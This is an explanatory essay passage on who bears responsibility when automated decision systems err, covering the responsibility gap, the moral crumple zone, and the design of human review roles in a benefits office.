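### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

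In all these cases, someone could have done better. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn will also cause harm for which nobody has the control and knowledge that blame usually requires, because makers and users cannot fully predict what these machines will do after learning. He thought society must either stop using them, which he considered unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

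For example, the benefits system might have learned from old claims to treat a short letter from a doctor as a sign of mild illness. The supplier did not write that rule, the office's tests did not reveal it, and the official sees only a plausible recommendation. If a woman loses her benefit because her busy doctor wrote a short letter, it is hard to name anyone who should have known about the rule.

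A human reviewer can make this gap seem to disappear, because the reviewer's name is now on the file. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned about this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

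One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. An official whose screen shows the system's timeline but not the original letters would be in a similar position.

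Sometimes the nearest human does deserve blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Uber was also at fault, because it had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one, but prosecutors did not charge the company.

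Managers can also deserve blame for the role they design. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) argues that commanders can be responsible for harm caused by autonomous weapons because they are in command, even if the weapon selects the target. A head of claims likewise decides whether to use the system, who reviews its recommendations and how long the reviewers have. The head of claims cannot predict which claims the system will get wrong. But if tests show an error rate of 5%, giving the claims to someone who cannot correct the errors means accepting many wrong refusals in advance.

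This reply to Matthias holds for errors that an organisation knows about or could have found, but not for the pattern with short letters if the supplier and the office tested the system carefully. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as nobody may be to blame when a patient dies from an unforeseeable reaction to a properly prescribed drug. The office still has to correct the decision, explain it and look for other people it has refused for the same reason, none of which requires finding someone to blame. But an office that never tests its system should not get the same excuse, because offices could then avoid blame by not looking for errors.

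### One wrong refusal, four ways

In each case below, the official approves a refusal when the woman should have received an award, and her letter looks the same. The office must correct the decision whatever the reason for the error, but personal responsibility differs from case to case.

| What went wrong | The official answers for | Managers answer for |
|---|---|---|
| **No power:** the official found the misread date, but the software would not accept an award | Recording the disagreement and reporting the fault | The refusal, because they left the official no way to prevent it |
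| **No knowledge:** the official read the letters, but did not know that one walk could put someone with chronic fatigue in bed for two days | Attending any training on offer, and asking the medical adviser when unsure | Giving the claim to someone they had not prepared to judge it |
| **No time:** the official had 370 claims in a 37-hour week, or six minutes each | Warning that this was too little, and not claiming to have done a full review | The caseload, and the mistakes it was likely to cause |
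| **Did not look:** the official had the power, knowledge and time, but approved the refusal without opening the file | The failure to review the claim, and the refusal that followed | Failing to notice, if the software's records showed a habit |

An official without power can become partly responsible by staying silent. If the same fault leads to 30 more refusals and the official never reports it, they miss a chance to help prevent the later ones. The supervising solicitor in the English housing case was in a similar position once he had read the council's letter. After the official reports the fault, most of the responsibility passes to whoever received the report.

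An official who skipped three training sessions on fatigue conditions has less of an excuse than one whose manager cancelled them. Many officials will fall between these cases, such as those who attended the course a year ago and forgot the relevant part. More training makes more sense for them than a warning.

The official cannot be expected to read 370 files properly in the time available, but should be honest about what was left unread, for example by writing "summary only, letters not read" on the record. A manager who sees that note and sends the refusal anyway becomes responsible for the decision. If the official instead records a full review, they mislead the woman and the office, and deserve some blame for that even though the caseload was unreasonable.

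The official who did not look at the case has the least excuse and could fairly face discipline. But the office should first compare the official's review times with those of colleagues. If one person approves refusals in four seconds and everyone else takes 25 minutes, the problem probably lies with that person. If the whole team takes four seconds, disciplining only the official whose mistake reached a tribunal would make that official a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure of the wider system.

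Real cases will often involve several of these failures, so the office should check the software permissions, the caseload, the training record and the log of opened documents before it holds a disciplinary hearing. If it starts with the reviewer named on the file, it may not look for other causes.

### When two people each rely on the other

Adding a second reviewer can make responsibility less clear. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they used their framework to describe a hiring system that transcribes video interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager checks whether each applicant's score is suitable, while a technician monitors the system's overall performance. The manager might assume, for instance, that the technician's dashboard would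 catch a bad transcript, while the technician expects the manager to notice it. They identified the risk by writing down the roles and decision thresholds and did not observe it in practice, but they concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions.

The English cases were similar. In one, the law centre did not normally check its barristers' citations and trusted them to cite real decisions. When the council complained, the barrister drafted a reply, said she was still learning and asked whether the solicitor or the paralegal could review it. The solicitor approved it and asked only for "me" and "I" to be changed to "we". In the other, the solicitor's lawyer pointed out that a barrister had seen the documents and had not mentioned the fake citations, but the court still referred the solicitor to his regulator.

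If two officials each independently catch 80% of wrong recommendations, together they miss 4%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches just 50%, together they miss 25%, more than the 20% one careful official would miss alone.

A second signature on every refusal at the benefits office would therefore help only if each official knew what they were signing for. One could check the dates and medical conditions against the original letters, and the other could decide whether the evidence meets the benefit rules. Each would answer for their own part and for raising any mistake they noticed in the other's. The software could hold the decision letter until both had signed.
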